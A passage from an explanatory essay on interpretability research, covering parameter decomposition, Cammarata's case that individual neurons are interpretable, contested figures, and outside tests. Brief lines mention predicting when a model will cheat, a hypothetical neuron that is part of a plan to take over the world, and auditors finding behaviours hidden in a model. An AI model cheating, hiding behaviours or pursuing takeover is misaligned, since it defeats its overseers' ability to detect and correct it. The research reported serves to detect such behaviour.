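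Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey were at Goodfire by June 2025, when they published a second version, stochastic parameter decomposition. Each component now reads one direction and writes one direction, which takes 2,000 numbers instead of a million for a block of 1,000 by 1,000 weights. The method also trains small networks to predict how much each component matters for an input, then turns down the supposedly unimportant ones by random amounts. If the model's output changes, the prediction was wrong and training corrects it. This version worked on slightly larger models and was less sensitive to its settings.

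Toy models are a sensible place to start, but success on them doesn't show that a method will work on a large language model. SAEs also did well in simple settings before giving disappointing results in practical ones. In a large language model, the correct components aren't known, and two different ways of splitting the model into components may both get a low loss. Researchers would also have to show that the components help with a task such as predicting when a model will cheat, and that they work better than a probe.

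Parameter decomposition is still the clearest case here of researchers outside the labs choosing their own question. It began as a response to problems with SAEs, when the labs had invested heavily in them, and no frontier lab seems to have contributed to the first two versions. But only a few people did the work, and their employer changed within months.

### Cammarata's case for individual neurons

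Goodfire's most widely discussed research returned to studying individual neurons, an approach the field had largely given up. Many early interpretability researchers abandoned it because a single neuron often seemed to do several unrelated jobs, which made SAEs look necessary. Nick Cammarata helped persuade them. At OpenAI in 2020, he and Chris Olah described a neuron in the image-recognition model Inception v1 that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. He came away from the subject pessimistic, according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*.

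In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that he and others had misread the evidence. The cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* explains that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. The suppression makes the new account more convincing, because a list of things that activate the neuron would give no basis for predicting what should suppress it.

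Cammarata took back a second piece of evidence. In 2020, he and Olah had shown a car feature that seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They thought the model was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published example of the right kind.

The rest of Cammarata's case comes from new experiments. Almost none of the neurons in Inception v1's last layer were easy to understand. He changed the model's design in ways that help deep networks learn, without changing its size or training data, and reports that 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons became easy to understand. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

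For language models, he attributes many apparently mixed neurons to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron picks up related uses during training. One that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Other neurons only seemed mixed because the tools were poor. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions until Cammarata noticed that it was often predicting the word "boat", which the tool had missed because it analysed only the preceding text. TheZvi quotes a similar case, in which a neuron responded to "pr", to strings of computer code and to some Bengali. Cammarata decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, and found that they were also "pr" words.

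### Why the percentages are hard to compare

Three figures spread quickly after the essay came out.

| Model | Date | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | Neurons with a short explanation that captured over half the variation in their activations | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job | About 90% |

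The 2023 figure of 1.7% comes from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, in which GPT-4 wrote the explanations. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons passed. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives the 70% figure for the same model. With a sample of 500, chance could move that figure by about 4 percentage points either way, much less than the rise from 1.7%.

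Most of the difficulty is in defining success. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 for a text about the Titanic, 4 for one about steam engines, 4 for one about a sea voyage, and 0 for two others. Someone looking at its strongest activation would say it has one main meaning. An explanation that only separates the Titanic from everything else can at best predict 6 for the first text and 2, the average of the other four, for each of the rest. That captures 44% of the variation, so the neuron fails the 2023 test but could pass the 2026 one. The explanations have also improved, because the researchers now use much better AI to write and check them. The published figures do not separate the effect of better AI from that of an easier test.

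The figure for Qwen3-32B also differs because it counts poles rather than neurons. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, and a neuron's two poles can have different functions. If each pole independently had a 90% chance of having one main function, both poles would have one in only 81% of neurons, and some of those neurons would still have two unrelated functions, one at each pole. Cammarata says that another 7% of poles have two related functions and that he does not yet understand 2% to 4%. He calls the audit preliminary and warns that the numbers depend on how the researcher treats weak activations and what counts as one thing.

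*NeuronScope* (2026), published nine months earlier, shows how much that choice matters. It uses AI agents to break a neuron's behaviour into small conditions and then groups similar ones. In one layer of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, a version of the method found an average of about five groups per neuron. For example, it might separate a neuron's response to words about causes from its response to prepositions. Researchers will often find what they look for, whether that is several separate meanings or one unifying idea. A better test of a description is whether it predicts what the neuron does next.

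### Objections and outside tests

Nanda thought that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning was too loose and that several of Cammarata's examples still looked like mixtures of meanings. He also worried that studying neurons separately could not guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times reports his example that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

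Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford, one of the researchers behind AxBench, called the essay little more than a hunch. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

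The structure of the model is another reason to expect combinations to matter. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 layers but passes only 1,600 values from one layer to the next. Even if every neuron has one clear meaning, the neurons' outputs have to share those 1,600 values. Researchers often apply SAEs to these shared values, so SAEs could still be useful even if individual neurons were easy to interpret.

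Goodfire published more careful measurements in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. They kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that weak activations matter little and that researchers can concentrate on strong ones.

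Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions on new text. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results partly address the complaint about loose definitions, because vague descriptions would not predict so well, although distinguishing a relevant passage from a random one is fairly easy. The researchers also switched neurons off and had the model imitate them token by token from their descriptions, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

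Within three weeks, an outside group had checked the measurement on more models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to limit the rise in its error to 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Size of models | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 |
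| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The study also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% covered only the chosen experts and left out one expert that is always on. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the neurons in use. Both findings support Hilton's worry about the size of the task, though neither refutes Cammarata, whose main claim is about what single neurons mean. An AI agent that took one second per neuron would need more than three days to go through the 286,000 that the largest Gemma model uses for a single token.

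Two Anthropic researchers, one of them on its fellowship programme, reached a more favourable result in the same month (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examined what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. These seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John". In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Much of the argument about mixed neurons may therefore have arisen because researchers looked only at what makes a neuron fire.

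Their second paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks like those on which SAEs had done poorly. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons were better than a keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model. These early results are better than those of SAEs on AxBench, although the tests were different and nobody yet knows how well the approach works on closed models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that labs may use designs that outsiders have never seen.

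### How much of this work came from former lab staff

Cammarata's career supports both sides. The research on neurons that he returned to was partly OpenAI's, and OpenAI paid for the 2023 project that gave him his point of comparison. Tom McGrath, a co-author of the November paper, came from DeepMind. A sceptic could fairly say Goodfire was finishing work begun in the labs. But Goodfire employed Cammarata to re-examine a question that most of the field considered settled, and his answer contradicted his own earlier papers.

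Other researchers outside the labs had meanwhile continued to study neurons. Tigges and colleagues cite eight studies from 2021 to 2026 that treated neurons as meaningful, including work from Tel Aviv University and Transluce. Arora and Wu, who had led AxBench, also led Transluce's November 2025 study of neuron circuits, almost a year before Cammarata's essay. Curt Tigges, first author on Goodfire's paper, had earlier led the study of how circuits develop in EleutherAI's Pythia models.

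| Work | Where researchers did it | Connection with a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs on Pythia, 2023 | EleutherAI, MATS and Apollo Research | The first author later joined Anthropic |
| AxBench, 2025 | Mainly Stanford | It tested models and SAEs from Google DeepMind |
| Parameter decomposition, 2025 | Apollo Research, then Goodfire | Stefan Heimersheim, who worked on the first version, is now at Google DeepMind |
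| Neuron circuits, 2025 | Transluce | Anthropic and OpenAI employees donate to Transluce |
| Individual neurons, 2026 | Goodfire | Cammarata came from OpenAI and McGrath from DeepMind |

Former lab staff were therefore important to the work on neurons, but the other four projects did not depend on them in the same way. In two of the five cases, a lab later hired someone who had helped develop the method outside the labs. The labs gave ideas to outsiders and also got ideas from them, which the citation counts tend to obscure.

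Outside researchers have probably been most useful as critics. AxBench, the work on feature absorption and the test of 23 models all needed only released models and modest computing, and a critic does not have to stay with a method for years. Outside researchers have also continued work on unfashionable methods, though for SAEs this sometimes meant only a few people. They have started fewer new lines of research, and these are the most fragile. Most of the people who know parameter decomposition well now seem to work at Goodfire, so if a lab hired two or three of them, it could set the method back more than if Google DeepMind closed its whole interpretability team.
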